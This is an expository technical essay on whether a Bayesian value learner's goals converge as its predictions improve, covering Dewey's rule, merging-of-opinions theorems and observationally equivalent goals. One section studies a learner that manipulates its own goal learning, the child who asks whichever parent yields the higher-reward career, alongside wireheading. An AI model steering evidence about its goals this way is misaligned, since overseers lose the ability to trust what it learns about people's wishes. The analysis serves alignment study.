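# Whether a value learner's goals converge as its predictions improve

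## What is a value learner, and what would it mean for its goals to converge?

A value learner is an agent that maximises expected utility while uncertain which utility function is the right one. It starts with a range of candidate utility functions and a probability for each, and updates the probabilities based on what it observes. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed the idea as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A reinforcement learner pursues the reward itself, whatever its designers hoped the reward would stand for, and Dewey argued that the goals of such agents will often conflict with people's.

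Most of the mathematics comes from universal artificial intelligence, a theory of agents that start out knowing almost nothing about their surroundings. Marcus Hutter began developing the theory in 2000. Under fairly mild conditions, such an agent's predictions approach the truth. Whether the agent also comes to have the right goals as its predictions improve depends on what one means by that, and there are at least five things one could mean.

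The word "value" has two meanings in this literature. In "value learner" it means what somebody cares about, and in "value function" it means an expected payoff. Here, *goal* means a utility function, and *value* means an expected discounted utility, as defined below.

### The agent, the environment and the mixture

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes the standard setting as a loop. At each time step the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which in Leike's setting consists of an observation and a numerical reward. A value learner does not need the reward, so its percept may be just an observation. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy gives the probabilities of the next action for every possible history, and an environment gives the probabilities of the next percept for every history and action. Most theory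 of reinforcement learning assumes that the next percept depends only on the last percept and action. This setting does not make that assumption. The next percept may depend on something the agent did a million steps ago, some actions may be irreversible, and the same situation may never recur.

The agent does not know the true environment, μ. It has a countable class of candidates (all environments that a computer program could simulate, for instance) and a prior w that gives each of them a positive probability. After a history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior probability of a candidate ν into a posterior probability:

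wₕ(ν) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h), where ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h), summed over all candidates.

Here ν(h) is the probability that ν assigns to the percepts in h, taking the actions in h as given. The mixture ξ is the agent's overall prediction, an average of its hypotheses weighted by their current probabilities. Almost every positive result in the theory requires a grain of truth, meaning that μ has positive prior probability. Leike considers this a weak assumption if the class is large enough.

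Utility that arrives over an endless future can add up to infinity. The agent therefore gives each step t a discount weight γₜ ≥ 0, and these weights have a finite sum. The weight that remains at time t is Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ + … Let a goal u assign to every finite history a number between 0 and 1, the utility of the step that has just ended, which is the form that Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives to goals. If h is the history just before step t, the value of a policy π in environment ν under goal u is

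Vₕ(π, ν, u) = (1/Γₜ) · E[γₜuₜ + γₜ₊₁uₜ₊₁ + …],

where uₖ is the utility of step k and the expectation runs over the futures that π and ν produce from h onwards.

The division by Γₜ matters more than it may seem to. Take the most common scheme, geometric discounting, with γₜ = 0.9ᵗ. The remaining weight is 9 at the first step and about 0.00027 at the hundredth. Without the division, the difference between the best policy and the worst would shrink to nothing on its own, and any two agents would "converge" merely because little was left to play for. With it, a policy that earns utility 1 at every step has value 1 at every time, and a gap that persists shows up as a gap. (The weights themselves do not change with time: step 500 counts γ₅₀₀ whether the agent plans for it at step 1 or at step 499, so the agent has no reason to revise its plans just because time has passed.)

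### A reward maximiser knows its goal from the start

For AIXI, the central agent of the theory, each percept consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its prior gives each environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), up to a constant, where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that describes ν, so simpler environments start out more probable. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under the resulting mixture. No computer can do this exactly, but AIXI serves as an idealisation of an agent with unlimited computing power and very few preconceptions. In Hibbard's notation, it is the special case in which u returns the latest reward.

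AIXI must learn which actions lead to reward, but each percept includes the reward for that step, and the function that extracts the reward never changes. AIXI is therefore uncertain only about its environment, and the question of whether its goals converge does not arise. A value learner may never observe the utility of a step. It has to infer that utility, and its inference can stop making progress.

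Wyeth and Hutter (2025) treat the general case rigorously in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They extend AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function on whole histories and prove that an optimal policy exists. The extension is complicated by hypotheses in AIXI's class that may stop producing predictions after finitely many percepts. With rewards, the easy convention is that the agent collects nothing more once the history ends. In one of their examples, a safe action earns 1 per step, while a risky action earns 2 but ends the history with probability 1/2 each time. With discount weights that halve at every step, always playing safe has value 1 and always taking the risk has value 2/3. For a utility function over whole histories, there is no such convention, so somebody has to decide how good a history is if it breaks off. One can avoid the question by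 admitting only environments that always deliver a next percept. This restriction loses some generality but does little harm here, because the problem of converging goals arises in full without the hypotheses it excludes.

### Dewey's rule

In a passage that the forum wiki entry *Value Learning* quotes, Dewey describes an agent with "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each of them given the interaction history. Write h for the history so far, h′ for a complete history that begins with h, and U(h′) for the total utility that goal u gives to h′. In terms of policies, Dewey's rule is to choose the π that maximises

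Σ P(h′ | h, π) · [ Σ P(u | h′) · U(h′) ],

where the outer sum runs over possible futures h′ and the inner one over goals u. The agent goes through the futures one at a time. It scores each by the average of the candidate goals, using as weights the probabilities those goals would have *if that future came to pass*. Then it multiplies by the probability of the future and adds up.

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that delivers a sandwich to someone who may be at work or at home. The correct utility function depends on where the person is, so the drone should update its goal when it learns the location. Suppose the drone starts at even odds and then sees the person's car in the drive, which is four times as likely if the person is at home. The probability of the goal "sandwich delivered to the house" rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The drone gives a high score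 to futures in which it first checks the drive, because in those futures it tends to deliver the sandwich to the place favored by the goal it then considers probable.

The rule doesn't specify where the numbers P(u | h′) come from. Dewey claims that a value learner can learn any initially unknown utility function so long as its designers supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about that function, and the difficulty lies in supplying it. Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose one way to do so in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has an explicit prior over a class of functions from states of the world to rewards, and it treats a reward as evidence about which function is right, where AIXI would treat it as the payoff. If the agent receives reward r in state s, it rules out every candidate with u(s) ≠ r. A chess program of this design may not know at first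 which positions are good, but it can infer this from the rewards it gets. The designer must still stipulate the prior and the link between reward and utility, because Bayesian updating can't produce them.

### Pairs of environments and goals

To compare learning about the world with learning about goals, it helps to put both into one prior. Let the agent's hypotheses be pairs (ν, u), an environment together with a goal, and let w(ν, u) be the prior probability of the pair. Percepts come from the environment, so the probability of a history depends on ν alone, and after history h the goal posterior is

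wₕ(u) = Σ w(u | ν) · wₕ(ν), summed over environments,

where w(u | ν) is the probability of goal u given environment ν, a number that the prior settles before the first percept arrives. Everything such a learner ever finds out about its goal, it finds out by finding out which environment it is in. The drone has two pairs, (person at home, deliver to the house) and (person at work, deliver to the office), and the car is evidence about goals only because the prior ties each goal to a place.

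With a prior over pairs, Dewey's rule also becomes simpler. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a future times the probability that a pair would then have equals the present probability of the pair times the probability of that future under the pair. So it makes no difference whether the agent weighs goals by its future beliefs or by its present ones. Apart from utility already earned and a constant factor, the agent maximises

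Vₕ(π) = Σ wₕ(ν, u) · Vₕ(π, ν, u),

which is the value of π as the learner itself estimates it.

This recasting excludes some cases that Dewey's rule allows. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who settles on a career by asking one parent, whose answer becomes the child's goal. The banker's goal gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1. Suppose the child knows in advance that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". Dewey's rule allows the probability of each goal to depend on the answer in this way, and a child who follows it asks the mother, since the future in which banking is the goal has the higher score. No prior over pairs can reproduce this case. The child already knows the environment, so under such a prior no answer could change the posterior over goals, yet here either answer makes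 one goal certain.

The trouble remains even if the child is ignorant. Suppose all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Choosing a parent no longer changes the odds of either career, but a prior over pairs still cannot fit. Take the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of banking while this world is still possible, so banking must have probability 1 in it. By the same reasoning, a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain of medicine, so banking must have probability 0 in that world. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if it comes from a fixed link between environments and goals, and only those processes fit the form of pairs. Adopting that form therefore assumes that the agent's actions cannot alter which goal is right, and that there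 is a fact about which one is. This is a substantial assumption, particularly about human preferences. It also helps the learner by ruling out manipulation, so if goals still fail to converge, manipulation is not the cause.

### Five things that convergence can mean

Suppose the learner gives the true pair (μ, u₀) positive prior probability. "Its goals converge" could mean any of the following, each holding with probability 1 as the history h grows.

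| Name | Condition |
|---|---|
| Settling | For every goal u, the posterior probability wₕ(u) approaches some limit. |
| Identification | The posterior probability of the true goal, wₕ(u₀), approaches 1. |
| Agreement | Two learners with different priors receive the same history, and the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of goals approaches 0. |
| Accurate self-valuation | The learner's estimate of its own policy's value, Vₕ(π), approaches the true value, Vₕ(π, μ, u₀). |
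| Optimal behaviour | The true value of the learner's policy approaches the best value that any policy could attain from h onwards. |

Reinforcement learning researchers call the last condition asymptotic optimality. They usually define it for rewards and require it to hold in every environment in a class.

Settling comes free. Before a percept arrives, the learner's expectation of its next goal posterior equals its present one, because the percepts that would raise a goal's probability exactly balance those that would lower it:

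Σ ξ(e | h, a) · wₕₐₑ(u) = wₕ(u), summed over the possible next percepts e after action a.

A process with this property is a martingale, and a standard theorem shows that a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1, here under the mixture. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses this argument for the posterior probabilities of environments, and it also applies unchanged to goals. The true probability of convergence is also 1, because the mixture gives every event at least w(μ) times its true probability, so any event with probability 0 under the mixture has true probability 0.

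The theorem does not determine where the limit lies. If no percept bears on the choice between two goals, a learner that starts at 50:50 stays there forever, so its goal posterior converges trivially. Convergence therefore does not guarantee that a learner identifies the right goal. It also does not guarantee that two learners agree, since another learner that starts at 90:10 will stay at 90:10.

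If both learners achieve identification, they agree. A particular pair can also agree without it. For example, two learners may disagree about the weather but both hold 50:50 odds on a question about goals that no percept bears on. They agree about goals but never learn the answer. Agreement between *every* pair of priors that give the same hypotheses positive probability, however, does require identification. For any learner, we can build a second one by multiplying the prior odds on u₀ by nine. Percepts multiply both learners' odds by the same factors, so the second learner's odds always remain nine times as high. If the first learner's probability for u₀ tends to 0.5, the second's tends to 0.9. The two probabilities can converge to the same value only at 0 or 1. A lemma that Leike and colleagues take from earlier work by Hutter rules out 0, because the posterior probability of the true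 hypothesis does not vanish. Agreement across all such priors is therefore equivalent to identification, so anyone who hopes that evidence will remove the influence of the designers' initial guesses about goals is hoping for identification.

A learner that identifies the correct goal also comes to estimate the value of its own policy accurately. Leike proves that, with a grain of truth, the value a Bayesian agent assigns to its own policy approaches the policy's true value. The theorem is about rewards, but the proof only requires values to be expectations of a quantity between 0 and 1, so it holds for any fixed goal of the kind defined above. If the learner still assigns probability 0.01 to wrong goals, this adds at most 0.01 to the error in its estimate.

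A learner can estimate its own value correctly without ever learning which goal is the true one. Suppose the true goal gives utility 1 to a served cup of tea or coffee, and a rival goal gives it to tea alone. A learner that always serves tea has value 1 under both goals and estimates its value correctly, but it may never find out which goal is true. A second learner with different prior odds may do the same, so accurate self-valuation does not guarantee agreement either. Nor do settling and agreement guarantee accurate self-valuation. If two learners divide their belief evenly between a goal u₀ and its exact opposite, 1 − u₀, and nothing they see distinguishes the two, both estimate the value of every policy at 1/2, whatever its true value. They are therefore indifferent between all policies and have no reason to behave well.

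Even an agent that has identified its goal may never learn to behave optimally. Suppose an agent knows that its goal is coins and stands before two doors. The left door yields utility 0.5 per step. The right door shuts behind the agent permanently, and the agent assigns probability 0.1 to finding utility 1 per step behind it and 0.9 to finding nothing. Going right has an estimated value of 0.1, so the agent takes the left door forever and correctly judges its own policy to be worth 0.5. If the coins are behind the right door, the best attainable value is 1, and the agent always falls 0.5 short. Leike warns, of his own theorem, that the agent learns the value of what it does but may never learn the value of other actions. Leike and colleagues add that this failure is typical: agents that simply maximise expected reward under a Bayesian mixture are in general not asymptotically optimal.

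Good behaviour also doesn't show that the learner has the right goal. Suppose the learner divides its belief evenly between u₀ and a copy at half scale, u₀/2, and no percept separates them. Both goals rank all policies in the same order, so the learner acts optimally from the first step. Yet it never identifies its goal, a second learner with different prior odds never comes to agree with it, and it estimates the value of its own policy at three quarters of the true figure. The scale of a utility function makes no difference to an agent with only that one goal, but it matters once there is a third candidate that ranks policies differently, because the learner acts on the average of the candidates and a goal at half scale contributes half as much to that average.

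## Why do a Bayesian agent's predictions approach the truth?

The predictions approach the truth because the mixture never gives an event much less probability than the event really has. Hold the agent's policy fixed, so that every environment gives a probability to each set of infinite histories, and write w for the prior probability of the true environment μ. The mixture ξ is a sum of terms that cannot be negative, and one of them is w times the probability under μ. Hence, for every event A,

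ξ(A) ≥ w · μ(A).

Mathematicians say that the agent's distribution ξ *dominates* the true distribution μ, meaning that ξ gives every event at least w times the probability that μ gives it. The event may concern the next percept or the whole infinite future. If w is 2⁻²⁰, roughly one in a million, and the agent gives some event a probability of one in a billion, then the true probability is at most about one in a thousand. *Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2015) defines a grain of truth in an equivalent way, as the agent's distribution being a weighted average of the true distribution and some other one, however wrong the other may be.

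### A limit on the total error

The usual measure of error at a single step is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the next percept and the predicted ones. After history h and action a it is

D = Σ μ(e | h, a) · ln[ μ(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a) ], summed over the possible next percepts e.

The divergence, measured in nats, is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. For example, an agent that gives a fair coin probability 0.57 of landing heads has a divergence of about 0.01 nats.

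Dominance limits the sum of these errors. The ratio μ(h)/ξ(h) for a history of n steps is a product of n one-step ratios, so its logarithm is a sum of n terms, and the true expectation of each term is the expected error at that step. Since ξ(h) ≥ w · μ(h), the ratio never exceeds 1/w. Writing Dₜ for the error at step t, we get

E[D₁] + E[D₂] + … + E[Dₙ] ≤ ln(1/w), for every n.

Ray Solomonoff and later Marcus Hutter built their theories of universal prediction on bounds of this kind. If w = 2⁻²⁰, the total expected error over the agent's infinite life is at most 20 · ln 2, or about 13.9 nats. The expected error can therefore exceed 0.01 nats at no more than 1,386 steps, but the bound doesn't limit how late those steps can occur. Leike notes that Solomonoff's predictor makes only finitely many mistakes on any infinite sequence that a program can generate, though the probability it assigns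 to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function.

We can also bound the number of wrong guesses made by an agent that always guesses the percept it considers most probable. Suppose first that the environment is deterministic. Whenever the agent guesses wrong, it gave the actual percept a probability of at most 1/2, so ξ(h) at least halves. Since ξ(h) never falls below w = 2⁻²⁰, the agent guesses wrong at most 20 times.

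In a random environment even a predictor that knows μ makes mistakes, so the fair test is to compare the Bayesian agent with that predictor. Take 10,000 flips of a coin that lands heads three quarters of the time. The informed predictor always guesses heads and is wrong 2,500 times on average. Hutter's general bound limits the Bayesian agent to about 554 additional mistakes. Leike proves a sharper bound for environments in which the probability of the next bit always stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2. Here that distance is 1/4, and the limit drops to about 55. The general bound is loose mostly because it also covers nearly fair coins, where guessing the less likely side adds few expected mistakes.

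### From the next percept to the whole future

Some questions concern infinitely many percepts at once. Whether all ravens are black is one of them, since no finite number of black ravens can prove it. To cover such questions we need to compare forecasts of the entire future. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. (Some authors, including Levy, double it.)

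David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central theorem in 1962. Suppose that every event with probability 0 under ξ also has true probability 0, a condition known as *absolute continuity*. Then, with true probability 1, the total variation distance between the agent's forecast of the whole infinite future and the true distribution of that future approaches 0 as the history grows. For example, if all ravens are black, the agent's probability that they are all black approaches 1.

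A grain of truth implies absolute continuity, but the converse is false. In an example from Leike, a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 until its first tail and is fair from then on. A forecaster who assumes the coin is fair from the start gives a run of t heads only (3/4)ᵗ times its true probability, so no fixed w satisfies the grain-of-truth condition. Absolute continuity still holds, because a tail eventually arrives with probability 1, and after that the forecaster is exactly right.

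The proof uses the ratio Zₙ = μ(hₙ)/ξ(hₙ), where hₙ is the history after n steps. For an agent with a grain of truth, w · Zₙ is the posterior probability of the true environment. Zₙ is a martingale under the mixture, and because it cannot be negative, it converges with probability 1 to a limit, Z∞. The true probability of any event equals the mixture's expectation of Z∞ over that event. This expectation is 0 over the event that Z∞ = 0, so Z∞ is positive with true probability 1. *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from QuantEcon's online economics course, gives the full argument.

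Bayes' rule also connects the two forecasts. To turn the mixture's forecast after hₙ into the true one, multiply the probability of each infinite future by Z∞/Zₙ, the factor by which the ratio still has to change along that future. The total variation distance between the forecasts is therefore

½ · E[ |Z∞/Zₙ − 1| ],

where the expectation is the mixture's, given hₙ. As Zₙ settles down, this factor comes close to 1 on all but improbable futures. The remaining danger is that a few improbable futures with enormous factors keep the expectation up. With a grain of truth this can't happen, because Z never exceeds 1/w. In the general case, the proof cuts Z∞ off at a large number M and deals with the excess separately.

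The distance need not fall at every step. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible outcomes in which the first observation raises the expected distance from 0.200 to 0.233 and the second brings it to 0. Absolute continuity is also necessary. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1994 that if a forecaster considers possible exactly the finite histories that can actually occur, and its forecasts of the whole future become right in this sense, then it must have satisfied the condition from the start.

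Cohen and Hutter (2020) show in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that if an agent has a grain of truth, its most probable hypotheses become accurate individually, not just on average through errors that cancel out. If the hypotheses are ranked by posterior probability and taken from the top until together they hold more than, say, 95% of it, the total variation distance between the truth and the worst hypothesis in this group also approaches 0. Roughly, each hypothesis either comes to predict correctly or loses its weight.

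However, the agent's predictions can become accurate even if it never identifies the true environment. Suppose the first flip of a coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads, and a rival hypothesis puts it at 0.9 but agrees with the truth about every later flip. If the first flip lands heads, the rival's odds relative to the truth are multiplied by 1.8, and later flips don't change them. From the second flip on, the agent gives the correct probabilities whichever hypothesis it believes.

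### Strong and weak merging

Blackwell and Dubins proved *strong merging*, in which the predicted and true distributions over the whole infinite future become close in total variation. Kalai and Lehrer also studied a weaker notion, *weak merging*. For a fixed number of steps m, the *finite-window prediction error* is the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions over the next m steps. Weak merging means that this error approaches 0 for every fixed m, with probability 1 under the true distribution.

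The logarithmic bound is enough to show that an agent with a grain of truth achieves weak merging. Each step belongs to at most m windows of length m, so the expected divergences over all such windows add up to at most m · ln(1/w). A sum of non-negative terms with a finite expectation is finite with probability 1, so the divergences approach 0 with probability 1. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the divergence, so it also approaches 0.

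A forecaster can also merge weakly without merging strongly. Suppose a coin is fair, and a forecaster gives heads the probability

1/2 + 1/(2√(t+1))

at step t, whatever the earlier flips were. The forecast starts at about 0.854, has come down to 0.55 by step 99 and stands at 0.505 by step 9,999. The error over a window is at most the sum of the errors on its individual flips, so for the m flips that begin at step t it is at most m/(2√(t+1)). For ten flips beginning at step 9,999 that is 0.05. It approaches 0 for every fixed m, so the forecaster merges weakly with the truth.

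Over the infinite future, the forecaster's distribution and the true one disagree as much as two distributions can. They are *mutually singular*, meaning that some event has probability 1 under one and probability 0 under the other. Suppose a head at step t scores +1/√(t+1) and a tail scores −1/√(t+1), and consider the sum of the first n scores divided by ln n. For a fair coin, this ratio tends to 0 with probability 1. Under the forecaster's distribution, the expected score at step t is 1/(t+1), and the ratio tends to 1 with probability 1.

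Shizuo Kakutani's 1948 criterion gives the same answer without requiring us to find the event. It applies to sequences of independent observations, provided that at each step the two distributions assign positive probability to the same outcomes. For a coin whose probability of heads is p under one distribution and q under the other, let ρ = √(pq) + √((1−p)(1−q)), which is 1 if p = q and smaller otherwise. If the sum of 1 − ρ over all steps is finite, each distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. If the sum is infinite, they are mutually singular. Here 1 − ρ is about 1/(8(t+1)), so the sum grows without limit, like ln n. It remains infinite however many initial terms are left out, so the total variation distance between the forecasts of the entire future equals 1 at every step. If the forecaster's bias had shrunk in proportion to 1/t, the sum would have been finite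 and strong merging would have followed.

This forecaster's total divergence from the truth after n flips is exactly ½ · ln(n+1) nats. Any positive prior weight w on the truth would keep the total bounded, but it grows without limit, so the forecaster has no grain of truth. Still, the total stays below 13.9 nats for about 2⁴⁰ flips, which is more than a trillion. An agent with prior weight 2⁻²⁰ on the truth is guaranteed the same bound. Whether an agent needs strong merging or only weak merging depends on how much the distant future matters to the values it estimates.

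### Only the policy followed

All of these results compare distributions over the histories that the agent's own policy produces. The inequality ξ(A) ≥ w · μ(A) also holds for any other policy, but the conclusion, "with true probability 1", then applies to the histories that policy would have produced, which the agent does not experience. The agent that always takes the left door can therefore stay wrong about what lies behind the right one.

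Cohen and Hutter extend the guarantee to forecasts of what would happen under a second policy, provided the agent keeps giving every action at least a fixed fraction, say 5%, of the probability that the second policy gives it. These forecasts also become accurate over any fixed number of steps, m. The agent has some chance of acting as the second policy would for m steps in a row, so persistent errors about those steps would show up in its own experience. The argument does not extend to the infinite future, because 0.05ᵐ approaches zero as m grows.

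### Without a grain of truth

If none of an agent's hypotheses is true, more evidence can make it more certain of a false one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 0.3 or with probability 0.75, and starts at even odds. After 200 flips with 100 heads, the odds are about 83,500 to 1 in favour of 0.3. QuantEcon explains that such an agent's posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth. Here that is 0.3, with a divergence of 0.087 nats per flip, compared with 0.144 for 0.75. The agent's forecast therefore stays about 0.2 too low, however many flips it sees.

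Making the class larger avoids this only up to a point, as Leike shows with a construction by Shane Legg. For any forecaster of bits, we can define a sequence in which the next bit is always the one the forecaster considers less likely (or either one in a tie). The forecaster never gives the actual bit a probability above 1/2, although someone who knows the rule can predict every bit correctly. If a program can calculate the forecaster's probabilities exactly, a slightly longer program can generate this sequence. So no forecaster whose probabilities a computer can calculate exactly has a grain of truth for every environment that a computer can simulate. Solomonoff's predictor does have one, but it is incomputable.

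Computable forecasters have weaker guarantees. Leike describes one called the speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. If a program can estimate the distribution in polynomial time, the speed prior's forecasts may still be wrong occasionally forever, but the fraction of steps at which they are substantially wrong approaches 0.

Lacking a grain of truth can also have only mild effects. An agent that spreads its prior smoothly over all possible biases of a coin gives each particular bias probability 0, so it has no grain of truth whatever the real bias is. Its forecasts of the next flip still converge to the true probability. But its forecast of the infinite future stays at total variation distance 1 from the truth, because it gives probability 0 to the event that the frequency of heads tends to exactly the true bias. Leike cites a result by Daniil Ryabko that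 no forecaster merges strongly with every such coin.

Two agents of this kind can merge strongly with each other even though neither will ever merge strongly with the truth. QuantEcon simulates a pair whose smooth priors lead them to expect heads on the first flip with probabilities 1/9 and 8/9. In 80 runs with biases drawn from the first agent's prior, the average distance between their forecasts of the future fell from 0.489 after 500 flips to 0.299 after 2,000, and it approaches zero as the flips continue. Agreement between Bayesians is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem.

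The assumption is hardest to defend when the environment contains other learners. Kalai and Lehrer considered players of a repeated game, each of whom predicts the others and makes the best reply to those predictions. They showed in 1993 that if the players' beliefs satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition, play comes to resemble approximate equilibria, in which nobody could gain more than a little by acting differently. But what one player will do depends on what that player believes about the others, so the condition requires the players' beliefs to fit together before the game starts. Levy cites critics who object that this demands too much coordination, and that the condition fails in all but exceptional cases. (Leike constructs a class of environments that is large enough to include agents who themselves reason about the class, so the requirement is at least consistent.)

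Levy adds that even a grain of truth does not bring such players to an exact equilibrium. In a game with six players, a small error in the beliefs about one of them, of size δₙ³ on the nth relevant occasion, leads four others to shift their probabilities of acting by δₙ. Levy chooses the δₙ so that their cubes have a finite sum, which preserves the grain of truth, while their squares have an infinite one. Much as with the drifting coin, the infinite sum makes actual play mutually singular with the play of every exact equilibrium. The players' forecasts merge strongly with the truth, but their behaviour does not become exact equilibrium play in the long run, though it comes arbitrarily close over any fixed number of rounds.

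Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* gives a way to tell whether two agents meet the condition for merging, based on which sequences each regards as random. A sequence is *algorithmically random* relative to a distribution if it passes every statistical test of a certain computable kind. For example, a sequence that is random relative to a fair coin must have heads half of the time in the long run. Suppose a computer can calculate both agents' priors, and every sequence that is random relative to the first agent's prior is also random relative to the second's. Then the first prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the second, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem the second agent's forecasts merge strongly with the first's, with probability 1 according to the first agent.

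The argument starts by assuming that absolute continuity fails, so some event has positive probability for the first agent and probability 0 for the second. A program can then search for finite descriptions that cover a substantial part of this event according to the first agent but have ever smaller probability according to the second. Together, these descriptions form a test that all sequences random for the second agent pass and some sequences random for the first agent fail. The result holds for most of the standard definitions of randomness, but not for the weakest, weak 1-randomness, which does not even guarantee that frequencies converge.

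Zaffora Blando's theorem doesn't add to the pairs of agents that merge, since it works by establishing the old condition, absolute continuity, and for some definitions of randomness the two conditions are equivalent. The theorem is useful because it makes the condition easier to judge. Absolute continuity concerns all events, while shared judgements of randomness amount to expecting the same long-run regularities in the data. The drifting-coin forecaster doesn't share these judgements, because it is certain that the score will tend to 1, and in typical sequences of fair flips the score doesn't.

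## How can two agents agree on every prediction and still want different things?

Two hypotheses about what somebody wants can be *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they give every possible observation the same probability. Bayes' rule shifts the odds between two hypotheses only when one of them gave an observation a higher probability than the other did, so the odds between observationally equivalent hypotheses never change. Two agents that start with different odds on such hypotheses will keep those odds forever, even if their predictions match at every step.

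To prove this, take two pairs of an environment and a goal, (ν₁, u₁) and (ν₂, u₂), each with positive prior probability. Suppose that ν₁ and ν₂ give every percept the same probability after every history and action. Multiplying these probabilities along a history h gives ν₁(h) = ν₂(h), and ξ(h) cancels from the ratio of the two posteriors. Therefore

wₕ(ν₁, u₁) / wₕ(ν₂, u₂) = [w(ν₁, u₁) · ν₁(h)] / [w(ν₂, u₂) · ν₂(h)] = w(ν₁, u₁) / w(ν₂, u₂).

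This holds for histories of any length and for any policy, so neither more data nor more exploration changes the odds. It also holds whether or not the agent has a grain of truth.

### Tea or coffee

Suppose a person makes a hot drink every morning while an agent watches. Every afternoon the agent brings a second drink, tea or coffee, and the person drinks it without comment. The person picks tea on a fixed fraction of mornings, which the agent knows is either 0.6 or 0.8. This behaviour has two readings. On reading A, the person prefers tea and picks coffee by mistake. On reading B, the person prefers coffee but usually picks tea by mistake, perhaps by reaching for whatever is at the front of the cupboard. Many smokers would describe their own habit in much the same way as reading B. The drink the person prefers has utility 1, and the other has utility 0.

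After 100 mornings the agent has seen 80 teas and 20 coffees. If the odds between the two rates were even at the start, the odds for 0.8 over 0.6 are now

(0.8/0.6)⁸⁰ · (0.2/0.4)²⁰ ≈ 9,400 to 1.

The odds of A to B have not changed. If the rate is 0.8, each tea had probability 0.8 and each coffee had probability 0.2, whichever drink the person prefers. At the other rate, the probabilities also don't depend on which drink the person prefers.

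Suppose two agents share these even odds on the rate but differ about the readings. Agent X starts with probability 0.9 on reading A, and agent Y starts with 0.2. Both now give tea a probability of 0.79998 for tomorrow morning. Their forecasts have been identical since the first day, because a forecast depends only on the probabilities of the rates. Even if they had started with different odds on the rate, their forecasts would have merged, by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Yet X serves tea every afternoon, at an estimated value of 0.9, and Y serves coffee, at an estimated value of 0.8. If the person prefers tea, X's policy has a true value of 1 and Y's has a true value of 0, so Y will overestimate its own policy by 0.8 for as long as it runs.

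X and Y never change their minds about the person, so their failure might be easy to spot. A goal posterior can also move a lot and still end at a value determined by the prior. Suppose agent Z thinks that steady habits usually reflect what people want. It gives reading A probability 0.9 if the rate is 0.8, and 0.5 if the rate is 0.6. Agent W thinks that steady habits are usually compulsions, and gives reading A probability 0.1 if the rate is 0.8, and 0.5 if it is 0.6. Both consider the two rates equally likely, so Z starts with a probability of 0.7 for reading A and W starts with 0.3. After the hundred mornings, Z's probability has risen to 0.9 and W's has fallen to 0.1. They disagree more than they did at the start, even though they watched the same person and made the same forecasts throughout.

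In general, a learner that identifies the true environment μ ends with probability w(u | μ) on each goal u, and its designers chose that probability. Rohin Shah makes a closely related point in a comment on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a forum post by michaelcohen. He writes that the probability of the observations given a utility function "is arbitrary and not a fact about the world", so there is no way to ensure that designers get it right. michaelcohen agrees that the choice is arbitrary but is less convinced that making it well is prohibitively hard. The tea example is consistent with his view, since X does well if the person prefers tea, which most people would also have guessed. But X's 0.9 came from its designers, and the hundred mornings did not change it.

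### Why the goal posterior settles anyway

An agent's goal posterior is a martingale, so it converges, though not necessarily on anything true. A short proof also shows how far it can move as it converges.

Let pₜ be the agent's probability for reading A after t observations, and let dₜ = pₜ₊₁ − pₜ be the next change. Whatever has happened so far, the agent's expectation of dₜ is 0. It follows that the product of the changes at two different steps also has expectation 0. If we write pₙ − p₀ as a sum of changes and square it, the cross terms therefore vanish on average, which leaves

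E[d₀²] + E[d₁²] + … + E[dₙ₋₁²] = E[(pₙ − p₀)²] ≤ p₀(1 − p₀).

The inequality holds because a quantity between 0 and 1 with mean p₀ has variance at most p₀(1 − p₀). The expected sum of the posterior's squared changes is therefore bounded, even over infinitely many updates. For Z, which starts at 0.7, the bound is 0.21.

Since the sum is finite, its remainder after step n approaches 0 as n grows. By Kolmogorov's inequality, the probability that the posterior ever differs from its value at step n by more than ε after that step is at most this remainder divided by ε². This bound also approaches 0 for every ε > 0, so the posterior converges with probability 1. If the prior has a grain of truth, the posterior also converges with probability 1 under the true distribution.

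The proof does not depend on which reading is correct. X stays at 0.9, Y stays at 0.2, Z approaches 0.9 and W approaches 0.1, and all four are equally stable. When a goal posterior levels off, the data has stopped providing new evidence about the goal. This happens both when the agent has identified the goal and when the data cannot identify it.

Designers could use the budget to check from the prior, before they switch an agent on, whether it expects to find out what the person wants. An agent expects to use up the full p₀(1 − p₀) only if it expects to end up certain of A or certain of B. Z expects to end at 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability, so its squared changes add up to 0.04 on average, out of a possible 0.21. X expects to use none of its 0.09. Both fall short of the full budget, so neither agent expects to find out what the person wants.

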